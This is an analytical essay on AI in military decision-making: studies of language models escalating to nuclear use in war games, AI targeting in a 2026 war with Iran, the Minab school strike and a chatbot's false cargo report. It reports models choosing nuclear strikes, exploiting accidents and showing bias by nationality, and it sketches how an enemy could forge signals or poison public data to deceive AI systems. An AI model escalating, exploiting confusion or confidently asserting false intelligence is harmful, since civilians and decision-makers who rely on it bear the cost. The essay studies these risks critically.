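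GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers in this study, but used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's. The gap is partly due to counting games instead of answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28), and Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. The rest of the gap probably comes from the scoring, the deadlines and an opponent that was also escalating.

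There is thus no clear trend towards either restraint or aggression, and most of these models are already out of date. A result for one model may not even hold for others in the same family. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a leader could save 1,000 of their own country's civilians by killing 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. The pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and absent in Claude Opus 5.5.

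### Wording, chance and the choice of country

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting. This cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred at a rate of about six per ten games. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, cut the score by up to 48 per cent.

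Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. Their experiment shows that careless use may produce an aggressive result, but it covers only one model, and the average score still rose during the game under the best settings. If 50 words can make a model less aggressive, other wording might make it more aggressive, and staff in a crisis may well write prompts that express fear. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, three of the eight models chose nuclear options significantly more often, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

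The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear policies, which the models sometimes cited, rather than bias. In an earlier study of foreign policy more generally, by Jensen and colleagues, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain.

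The models' answers also varied by chance. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

### From simulated leaders to real staff work

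In most of these studies, the model plays a head of government, but military systems such as Maven mainly detect objects, rank targets and draft reports. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. The simulations are more relevant to a staff officer who asks a chatbot for ways to deter Russia, a use that Elbaum and Panter consider likely.

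Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. But experts in a war game know that nobody will die, so comparing models with them can't show how either would behave in a real crisis.

It is also hard to tell what causes the escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute and concluded that nobody knows whether the cause lies in the training data, the instructions or the rules. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that a language model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, as in Rivera's game, where GPT-3.5 wrote up the consequences. Matlin thinks such games are useful for finding faults in models but should not guide policy without an auditable argument that they are safe.

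How people use the advice matters more for current systems, but there is very little evidence about it. The experiments on West Point cadets and Israeli personnel did not ask participants to decide how far to take a crisis, although the Israelis' greater distrust of AI sources suggests that AI advice could slow escalation. In Lamparth's game, telling the expert teams that the AI weapon was more or less accurate had no significant effect on their choices. Of the findings in these studies, this comes closest to showing that AI does not make people escalate, but it concerns a weapon rather than an adviser, and a game with only 48 teams could have missed a moderate effect. A proper test would give the same crisis to expert teams with and without an AI adviser.

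An AI system that never recommends a strategy can still cause escalation by getting a fact wrong. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese ship in 2026 because of a false report that an analyst had produced with AI. Schneider told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment". For now, such errors seem a more likely danger than a chatbot that recommends nuclear war. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could also speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information, but they give no evidence that this has happened.

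### Provoking a force that reacts quickly

A weaker side may want its opponent to overreact, because the stronger side can lose allies and public support if it strikes the wrong target. Provocation does not require AI, and it can backfire badly. After Hezbollah's 2006 raid led to a month of war with Israel, Nasrallah said he would not have ordered the raid if he had known what would follow.

AI might make provocation easier. A group could park a fake launcher beside a school, imitate the radio traffic of a unit preparing to attack, or post false sightings for software to collect. It could also try to set two stronger powers against each other by making an attack look like the work of one of them. Cold War strategists called this catalytic war. Schneider warned in 2016 that defences that automatically hack back at intruders could act as tripwires.

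Speed makes it easier to deceive the system with forged signals because it leaves less time for checking. If each check catches 90 per cent of forgeries and there is time for two independent checks, one forgery in 100 gets through. An enemy who tries 20 times then has about an 18 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. With time for only one check, the chance is about 88 per cent. In practice the defender would probably become suspicious after the first few attempts, and the forger would have to know which signals the system uses and fake several of them at once.

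The documented false alarms closest to this were accidents. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false and did not pass it on as an attack. The report on the Chinese ship was also false, but there is no sign an enemy planted it. Payne's simulation hints at what might follow such an error. Only the player who had the accident knew about it, so the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack, and some models exploited the confusion instead of trying to clear it up.

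The idea that a weak enemy could start or widen a war by forging signals for an AI system is still only conjecture. Weaker forces have deceived stronger ones in other ways, as the Serbs did with decoys. A force that learns to distrust alarms because some may be forged would also be easier to surprise, as Israel was when it mistook Hamas's preparations for an exercise.

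## The Iran war of 2026: fast targeting and the Strait of Hormuz

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in a campaign the US called Operation Epic Fury. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day and quickly gained control of the air. The war is the largest test so far of AI decision support, which US forces used to help strike thousands of targets. Iran responded by attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz and was still attacking them in December.

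### How Central Command chose its targets

US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to find and rank targets for the American side of the campaign. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving US Air Force officer, describes Anthropic's Claude as an extra "reasoning layer" within Maven. The Arms Control Association adds that Maven helped staff reselect targets quickly, so Iran had less time to rebuild what it had lost.

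Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. According to DefenseScoop, he did not name the tools. The public therefore knows about Claude's role mostly from press reports, which conflict on whether it recommended targets.

*Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the US military used Anthropic's AI, Claude, although President Trump had told agencies and contractors to stop doing business with the company. The Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic over its terms of use and designated it a supply chain risk. The military may have kept using Claude because it could not easily replace the software in the middle of a war. If so, it had a milder form of Ukraine's problem with SpaceX.

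American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026), his written evidence to Congress, gives a total of over 13,500 strikes. A large base can need several strikes, so the closeness of the two totals suggests that some accounts use "target" and "strike" interchangeably.

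AI also sped up warnings to aircrews. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, said that threat intelligence now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A plane travelling at 900 kilometres per hour flies 300 kilometres in 20 minutes and less than one in three seconds, so the old warnings would often have come too late. Conley said he had data showing that the tool had saved many aircraft, according to C4ISRNET's *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. By then Iranian fire had brought down two American planes over Iran, in a campaign of more than 10,200 flights. Iran's air defences were weak and getting weaker, so the low losses don't prove that the tool worked, but this is still some of the best evidence that AI can make a force less vulnerable to surprise.

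### How much of the speed came from AI?

The first-day figure is the most famous and probably the least informative about AI. Cooper told the Senate that the operation followed months of planning, so staff had plenty of time to prepare the opening list. The opening day of the 1991 Gulf War included over 150 targets, but aircraft now carry far more precision weapons than they did then and could have struck many more targets in a day even with a list drawn up by hand.

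A comparison with Iraq in 2003 is more useful, because the Americans already had plenty of precision weapons by then. Cooper called the start of the Iran campaign nearly double the scale of that invasion's "shock and awe" bombing, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That is a large increase but hardly a revolutionary one. AI may have done more to reduce the number of people needed for targeting, as the Army's experiment with a 20-person targeting cell suggested.

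The best sign that AI increased the number of strikes is that the pace seems to have held up in the weeks after the war's opening. Central Command had reported about 2,000 targets by March 5, which leaves about 11,000 for the remaining 32 days, or roughly 340 a day. A force that has worked through its prepared list has to find new targets, and a system that continually proposed and ranked them would help explain the sustained pace. So would the collapse of Iran's air defences, which let more aircraft fly freely. Nobody has published a count of how many targets came from Maven's suggestions and how many from analysts working in the usual way.

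Most of the people who praise these tools have a stake in them. Palantir and Anthropic sell the software. Cooper and Conley command forces that use it, and Cooper gave his Senate testimony at a hearing on the next military budget. Their figures may well be right, but outsiders can't check them.

### Iran's cheap weapons

Iran had expected to lose its leaders and headquarters. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, the Revolutionary Guard Corps adopted what planners called a mosaic defence in 2005, in which local units can keep fighting without central command. Iran's foreign minister said that his country had spent two decades studying American defeats in neighbouring countries. Cooper reports more than 2,000 strikes on Iran's command system, along with desertions and confusion. Both accounts can be true, because the orders to keep threatening ships are simple and a local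 commander can receive them before the war starts, much as Van Riper's officers did in Millennium Challenge.

The weapons Iran relied on were simple too: mines, small boats, drones and missiles fired from trucks on the shore. Iran could disperse and hide them, and replace them fairly quickly. It also fired thousands of drones and missiles at Israel, American bases and Arab states that hosted them.

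American forces destroyed 161 Iranian vessels, by Cooper's count, and more than 90 per cent of a stock of over 8,000 naval mines. Millennium Challenge had left in doubt whether small boats and mines would defeat the US Navy in a real war, and in this one they did not. Iran did not need to defeat the Navy, because its targets were merchant ships, which have no armour, carry civilian crews and need insurance.

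A mine or drone can also deter ships that it never hits. If Cooper's percentage is right, Iran could still have had up to 800 mines. In 1988 a single Iranian mine nearly sank an American frigate, the *Samuel B. Roberts*. A shipowner cannot know how many mines, if any, lie ahead.

Destroying most of a stockpile may achieve little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Iran starts with 10,000 drones and needs one a day to keep shipowners afraid. If air strikes destroy 90 per cent of them, the remaining 1,000 will last almost three years. To leave Iran with only a month's supply, the Americans would have to destroy 99.7 per cent, including those in garages. Iran's actual rate was not much higher. The Washington Institute counted 33 attacks on commercial shipping in November, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). By contrast, US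 forces had averaged about 340 targets a day in the spring.

### Traffic through the strait

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through the Strait of Hormuz, which is about 40 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Traffic collapsed within days, from 116 crossings on February 25 to 57 on February 28, 20 on March 1 and 4 on March 2, according to International Monetary Fund figures reproduced in hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026). The drop was probably too fast for actual losses to explain. Owners and insurers stopped the voyages because they couldn't tell how great the danger was.

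Later figures seem to conflict. Those in the table come from EconoTimes, hormuz.now, FleetLeaks' *Iran's Strait of Hormuz Blockade Fails to Stop Oil Flows* (2026) and gCaptain's *Gulf Oil Exports Edge Down in November* (2026).

| Measure | Before the war | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Ships crossing with transponders on (EconoTimes) | About 138 a day | About 8 a day in early December |
| Ships crossing with transponders on (hormuz.now) | About 85 a day | About 3 a day in the week to October 22 |
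| Crude oil carried through the strait (FleetLeaks) | About 15 million barrels a day | 5.8 million in August, 9.4 million in September |
| Oil and fuel loaded by seven Gulf states (gCaptain) | About 22 million barrels a day | 18.4 million in most of November |

The gap between the ship counts and the oil figures is mostly due to tankers that switch off their transponders, the radio devices that broadcast a ship's identity and position. Stephen reported in *Great Hormuz escape* in August that 80 per cent of the traffic was "dark" and that US forces were protecting it. The headline described this as using Iran's own methods against it, since Iranian tankers had long gone dark to evade sanctions. The side with satellites and AI therefore relied partly on switched-off transponders to keep oil moving.

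The last row of the table also includes oil that never goes through the strait. Saudi Arabia can pump crude by pipeline to the Red Sea, the United Arab Emirates has a pipeline to a port on the open ocean, and Oman's main oil terminal is outside the strait. The FleetLeaks figures are therefore a better measure of Iran's hold on the strait, which weakened from August to September but did not end.

Ships kept using the strait as the attacks grew worse. gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026) reports that more than 26 oil, fuel and gas tankers crossed a day in the first 19 days of November, slightly more than on most days in October. At that rate, about 780 would cross in a month. At least 18 crude tankers were attacked in November, so the risk was very roughly 2.3 per cent per crossing, although some attacks took place in nearby waters and the traffic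 count misses some ships that had their transponders off.

That risk is frightening for a crew but not necessarily prohibitive for an owner. If a ship and its cargo are worth $250 million and an average attack destroys a tenth of that, the expected loss is about $575,000 per crossing, or 29 cents a barrel for a tanker carrying two million barrels. Nobody could have calculated this in March, but nine months of attacks made the danger easier to estimate and insure against, which may have weakened Iran's threat more than the bombing did. The human toll was still severe. By early December the International Maritime Organization had confirmed at least 147 incidents that damaged ships, and 26 deaths.

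All counts of Hormuz traffic are uncertain because both sides hide and jam signals. On November 23 an Iranian tanker with no previous record appeared to sail past the American blockade of Iran's ports. Its route was so unlikely that gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) treats it as a fake. Such a decoy consists only of radio messages and costs almost nothing.

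### The price of stopping drones and missiles

According to Cooper, American, Israeli and Arab air defences intercepted over 6,000 attack drones and more than 1,500 ballistic missiles. He says the attacks did much less damage than Iran intended mainly because the defenders shared a command network, with American crews working inside their partners' units.

The defence was also expensive. Before the war, a modern Patriot interceptor cost about $4 million, while common estimates for an Iranian attack drone ranged from $20,000 to $50,000. At $35,000 each, 6,000 drones cost about $210 million. Firing one Patriot at each drone would cost $24 billion, while firing one guided rocket from a plane at each, at about $30,000 per rocket, would cost $180 million. The defenders used a mixture of weapons, so the actual cost depends heavily on the mix.

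Ballistic missiles are a harder problem because few cheap weapons can stop them. Crews often fire two interceptors at each one. At that rate, using only Patriots against 1,500 missiles would have taken 3,000 interceptors, about six times what the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, produced in 2024. Crews also used other systems, so they fired fewer Patriots than that. Even so, by August stocks of interceptors and bombs were low enough to cause concern, according to Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*. AI can reduce waste by choosing which interceptor to fire at which missile, but it can't replace the interceptors already fired.

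The Americans, though the stronger side, also copied their enemy's use of cheap weapons. Central Command used long-range, one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, and Cooper says the drones achieved their results at about a tenth of the usual cost.

### What did Iran have left?

Cooper told the House in May that Iran retained only "nuisance capability", such as harassment and low-end drone and rocket attacks. According to the Pentagon, he told the Senate that Iran could no longer attack on the scale it had against Israel. He also rejected public claims that most of Iran's missiles had survived, according to *CENTCOM Chief Tells Senate Epic Fury Crippled Iran*, an automated news summary from Particle.news.

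His own wording leaves it unclear how much the strikes destroyed. In the written statement, he said that they "damaged or destroyed" over 85 per cent of the industry that made Iran's missiles, drones and ships. In the Senate, he said that they had destroyed 90 per cent. He also wrote that the strikes "destroyed or buried" much of Iran's stock of missiles, launchers and drones. Buried missiles can be dug up, so a count that includes them could be correct in April and badly out of date by July. The dispute over tanks in Kosovo was also about the difference between hitting a weapon and destroying it.

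Aircraft and satellites can show a collapsed tunnel entrance but not how many missiles are behind it. No one could verify where much of Iran's enriched uranium was, either. Just Security argues that this would require inspectors on the ground. It also argues that bombing had not settled the nuclear question, since another attack was needed within a year of the 2025 strikes on nuclear sites.

In July, Cooper reportedly told the White House and the Pentagon that Central Command had mostly exhausted its list of targets in Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) takes this from a report by the news site Axios, which cited unnamed sources. A target list contains only what intelligence has found, so Central Command could run out of targets while Iran still had weapons. If Iran had 1,000 mobile launchers and sensors could find only 800 of them, Central Command could destroy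 all 800 and still face 200.

The attacks at sea since then make the second explanation more convincing. Iran hit at least 19 crude tankers in October, a record, and almost as many in November. If Cooper is right, it did so with a small fraction of its old arsenal. Even if it had rather more left, "nuisance" was a poor prediction of what the remaining weapons could do.

### Did the AI fail, or did the strategy?

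There is little public evidence that Iran fooled Maven on a scale that affected the war. Nobody has shown, for example, that decoys absorbed a large share of the 13,500 strikes. Such evidence might exist in classified damage assessments, and in Kosovo, survey teams had to go in on the ground to find much of the comparable evidence. People trusted the targeting process too much in some cases, apparently including the strike on a school in Minab that killed 156 civilians. A flawless system would have spared the school, but it would not have reopened the strait.

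The system was limited rather than brittle. It could rank only the targets that sensors and agents had found, and these ran out gradually. Central Command knew this was happening, and Cooper reported it. A brittle system would have kept recommending targets with confidence after they were no longer valid.

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told O'Connor that the military used these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. The systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory, and he thinks leaders confused speed and scale with military success. Despite the headline about betrayal, the former officials O'Connor interviewed thought the AI had largely done what it was programmed to do.

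Feldstein's explanation is plausible but hard to prove. The Seventh Air Force counted trucks in Laos without AI, so leaders can evidently mistake activity for progress without Maven. AI may make that mistake more tempting by providing bigger numbers sooner. To show that it did, we would need to know whether leaders continued the bombing because of the target counts, and their private discussions may stay secret for decades.

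Cooper says that in less than 40 days the military met its objectives, which he defines as reducing Iran's ability to project power and threaten the region. By his figures, Iran's air force went from at least 30 flights a day to none, and 82 per cent of its air-defence missile systems stopped working. He has a good case on these points. But Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, concludes that the war achieved none of the four aims Trump set: ending the nuclear programme, cutting off Iran's allied militias, destroying its missiles and bringing down the regime. The verdicts differ mostly because Cooper judged whether the military had destroyed its targets, while Defense Priorities judged whether Iran had changed its behaviour or government.

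Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of war, argues in *The Iran War* (Just Security, November 20, 2026) that the United States has won nearly every engagement but is losing the war, and he calls strategic defeat likely. *Strategic Attack on Iran*, published in the same journal in August, explains how air power can win battles without winning a war. It draws on the political scientist Robert Pape, who found that bombing works best when it convinces an enemy that its plan can't succeed. Iran's plan required only a credible threat to shipping, which can survive the loss of most of the weapons behind it.

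The August article also blames the order of events. The opening strikes confused Iran's leaders and left them little time to react, but the Americans had no follow-up ready to exploit this. By killing Khamenei at the start, they carried out their greatest threat before they could bargain with it, and made Iran's rulers think they were fighting for survival. The campaign later alternated between strikes and pauses, and each pause gave Iran time to recover. US military leaders had foreseen that Iran might close the strait, but politicians rejected the warning. If that is right, better prediction would not have helped much, because the military's prediction was already correct.

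Events since August have weakened one part of this argument. The article said that Iran controlled the strait, but the following month crude shipments through it rose by more than half. In September, Iran also offered to open the strait for seven days and negotiate if the United States stopped its attacks. This suggests that the American blockade and the protection of tankers had some effect, and the war isn't over, so its result isn't final. But the recovery came from hiding and escorting tankers, which is defensive work, and only partly from striking Iran. The Americans were also working to restore traffic that had moved freely before they attacked.

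### How much does geography explain?

Another explanation rests more on geography than on software or strategy. Iran's coast runs the length of the strait, every tanker from Kuwait, Qatar or Iraq's main ports must pass close to it, and a truck carrying a missile can hide in the hills behind it. On this view, any Iranian government with a few hundred cheap weapons could frighten off shipping, however good the other side's targeting was. Defense Priorities comes close to this view in arguing that the war turned Iran's latent power over the strait into real and lasting leverage.

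Geography explains why so few weapons were enough. The same boats and drones would have been only a local problem on a coast without a strait. Geography also makes the war a poor guide to how AI targeting would perform against, for example, an attacking army that has to concentrate and move across open ground.

But the coastline was the same in February, when about 80 ships a day were crossing, and in September, when oil shipments were recovering. In the 1980s Iran and Iraq attacked hundreds of merchant ships in the Gulf without closing the strait. Geography gave Iran the option, and the decision to attack a government that believed it might not survive gave that government a reason to use it. Because the Americans relied on bombing, they could destroy what they found on the coast but could not occupy it.

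AI might still have helped more than it did. To hit a ship, Iran needs sensors to find it and a link to the crew that fires the weapon, and Just Security argues that striking these sensors and links is much more efficient than hunting small boats one by one. Maven is supposed to be good at finding such links in a mass of data. But if Iran's crews can watch from a beach and phone each other, there may be few sensors or links worth striking.

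By early December neither side had won. EconoTimes reports that the United States was enforcing a blockade to stop Iran's oil exports, that Iran was still attacking ships, and that at least 25 vessels were anchored off Iran's Hormuz Island with no departure date. Ships that did cross the strait used a narrow corridor near Oman that American forces patrolled.

### Claude on the other side

In September Anthropic disclosed that a user linked to Iran had tried to use Claude to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Claude was also part of the American targeting system.

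A chatbot could help a poorly funded navy by collecting scattered reports of ship movements, translating them, and writing a program to plot them on a map, which used to take a team of analysts. No public evidence shows that the Iranian attempt led to an attack. Anthropic has a commercial interest in publishing such a report, which advertises how closely it watches for misuse. But the disclosure is easier to believe because it also embarrasses the company, whose software the US military was using.

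The episode makes it harder to describe the war as AI against simple weapons. Iran's drones and mines are cheap, but a force that uses them can also rent some of the same software as its enemy for very little money. Using Claude carries a risk that couriers and flashing lights do not, because every question goes to an American company that can read it, close the account and warn the navy. Iran could avoid that by running a freely available model on its own computers, but that model would be some months behind the best.

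## AI-linked errors in the Iran war and the safeguards against them

Two errors in the American campaign show how false information can get through a fast system without enemy interference. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed a reported 156 civilians, including 120 pupils. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons, but officials caught the mistake in time.

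### How the school became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua's summary of CNN's reporting, describes satellite pictures showing that the school and the base shared a site in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A picture from December 2025 shows what look like many people playing in the yard. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

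In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that Central Command had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed an analyst's note identifying the site as a school, and that its systems were poorly connected.

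Both of the military's target databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Three people told CNN that senior officials ignored these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so staff first updated the mobile ones that most threatened American forces, such as missile launchers. Buildings may have seemed safe to leave until last because their coordinates don't change, even though their occupants might. The warning also applied to so many records that it couldn't have alerted staff to the school in particular.

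EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg. They said the Maven Smart System included the site among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said the specialists who assess the risk to civilians did not look at it, partly because of staff cuts.

| Check | What happened at Minab | Strength of the evidence |
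|---|---|---|
| Target record | It still listed the school as part of the base | Strong: several groups of officials, supported by satellite pictures |
| Database warning | Commanders approved targets without the update | Fairly good: three unnamed sources |
| Maven | The software recommended the site | Unnamed people involved in the review |
| Civilian-harm specialists | They did not assess the site | Unnamed people involved in the review |
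| Human approval | Somebody approved the strike | Official policy, with no evidence against it |
| Damage assessment | Within a week, analysts had evidence that the US had hit the school | Fairly good: three unnamed sources |

Counts of the dead vary. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes the figure of 156 to the local prosecutor. That figure includes 73 boys and 47 girls, although many reports call the building a girls' school. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and Iranian state media reported 182. The UN mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school, while Just Security describes three striking the compound.

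### Did AI cause the strike?

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March, citing sources, that people were at fault. It notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade supports this view. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but picked out the wrong building on a map, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake still had the embassy's old address.

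Bloomberg's later account gives AI a larger role. Its sources thought that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to Crust News, a partisan outlet relaying Bloomberg, the unpublished inquiry lists overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery as causes. In May, the Arms Control Association considered AI's role unclear.

These accounts are compatible. People left the record out of date, Maven used it, and staff may have treated Maven's recommendation as independent confirmation, although it only repeated the record.

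Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures, whether or not it created this one. Speed alone can amplify them. If one target record in 1,000 has an error this serious, a force that strikes 20 targets a day will make such a mistake about every 50 days. At 340 a day, roughly the American average after the first week, it will make one about every three days.

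Checking was still possible despite the speed. If one analyst needs an hour to update a record, 50 analysts could update 1,000 records in two ten-hour days, and the planning had lasted months. The shortage of time before the strike therefore resulted largely from priorities.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. An official told CNN that the findings reached Central Command in April and had been delayed since then by the need to look further into failures going back years (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). In May Admiral Cooper promised to publish the findings. Bloomberg reported in October that the Pentagon would wait at least until after the midterm elections on November 3. The Pentagon had set no release date by late October, and there appear to be no reports of a release since.

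Congress has pressed for the findings. In June, senators threatened in a draft defense bill to restrict three-quarters of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but the State Department did not consider the mission's report credible.

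The public account of Minab depends heavily on leaks. The sources agree that the record was outdated, and satellite pictures support this. Their claims about who was to blame deserve more caution, because the sources may work for one of the offices involved.

The dispute over damage assessment matters more for preventing the next error. A full assessment has three stages, ending with a thorough review of all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources said that nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July, and that Central Command had restricted the investigation's interviews to a handful of officers. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. That may be a sensible way to determine fault, but the staff choosing new targets needed to know immediately what had gone wrong.

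### The Chinese ship

CNN revealed the second error in September, citing four people familiar with the episode. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) dates the false report to the spring, and *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the rest of CNN's account.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found that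 the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the operation.

The analyst was the first check and didn't catch the error, though it isn't clear whether the analyst tried to verify the answer. The report's format then made the next check harder. Readers normally assume that somebody has weighed the sources behind a standard report, but AI can now produce the format without anyone doing so. Schneider told Keating that AI also makes it much harder for people to see where the data came from.

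Officials caught the error by going back to the original intelligence. Nobody has explained publicly why they did this. It may be routine before any boarding, in which case the military had a sound safeguard that came late, but if one officer became suspicious, the outcome depended a good deal on luck. Officials also had time to reconsider, because aircraft on their way to a ship can turn back.

One of CNN's sources thought the episode "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest. But the United States would have risked a clash with a nuclear power over cargo that did not exist.

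### What an enemy could do

Simple checks could have exposed both errors because nobody was hiding the truth. The school was visible from space, and the underlying intelligence about the ship did not support the chatbot's conclusion. An enemy who set out to deceive the system would try to corrupt the evidence people use to check it.

If someone had forged the manifest, officials who went back to it would have found the nuclear components listed there and might have felt more confident. If officials check the source nine times in ten, and this always exposes a chatbot's misreading, 10 misreadings in 100 get through. If the same check exposes only one forgery in five, 82 forgeries in 100 get through. To catch those forgeries, officials need evidence that the forger doesn't control, such as pictures of the ship being loaded.

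An adversary could probably influence the chatbot most easily through public information, because the chatbot mixed it with classified material. There is no public evidence that Iran tried this.

The two cases also show that an enemy may benefit from such mistakes without doing anything. Minab gave Iran a powerful accusation against the United States. A force that makes these mistakes on its own has little reason to assume it would do better against an enemy that tries to cause them.

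### New models within 30 days

American policy in 2026 has mainly aimed to speed up the adoption of AI. In January Hegseth published the AI Acceleration Strategy, which is meant to make the armed forces "AI-first". *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) explains its two most important provisions. The military must adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of release. A Barrier Removal Board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law.

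On June 5 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which also requires deployment within a month. One of its four pillars is "assurance", meaning work to ensure that AI is reliable and controllable. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum doesn't make any office responsible for assurance or direct any money to it.

The Pentagon has more AI models to test and less capacity to test them independently. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its independent office for operational testing to 46 people, about half its previous size. A year later, after the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon raised the number of companies whose advanced models could run on its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each company releases a new model every three months, testers will receive 32 a year, or nearly three a month.

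Thirty days is enough for some useful tests. If a model answers 3,000 representative questions without a serious error, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, because a model with that rate would pass only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At ten minutes per answer, three people could check them all in a month. But to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 answers without a serious error. The result would also apply only to questions like those in the test, and an enemy will try to create situations that the test didn't cover.

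The rules for AI-written intelligence are looser still. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces. American intelligence agencies have a general rule that analysts should describe the quality of their sources and their own uncertainty. But a chatbot can write a paragraph that appears to meet this rule, so a useful standard would require a named person to open the original documents before the report goes out.

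Soon after taking office, Hegseth dramatically scaled back a Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). We can't know whether its specialists would have caught the mistake at Minab, but looking for schools near targets was the kind of work they did.

Witnesses told Congress at a September 16 hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports this concern, since a person evidently approved it.

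### The case for speed

Delaying approval of a good tool also leads to deaths that the tool would have prevented. Maven's software spotted a shepherd near a planned strike much faster than an analyst had, and faster threat warnings may have saved aircrews over Iran.

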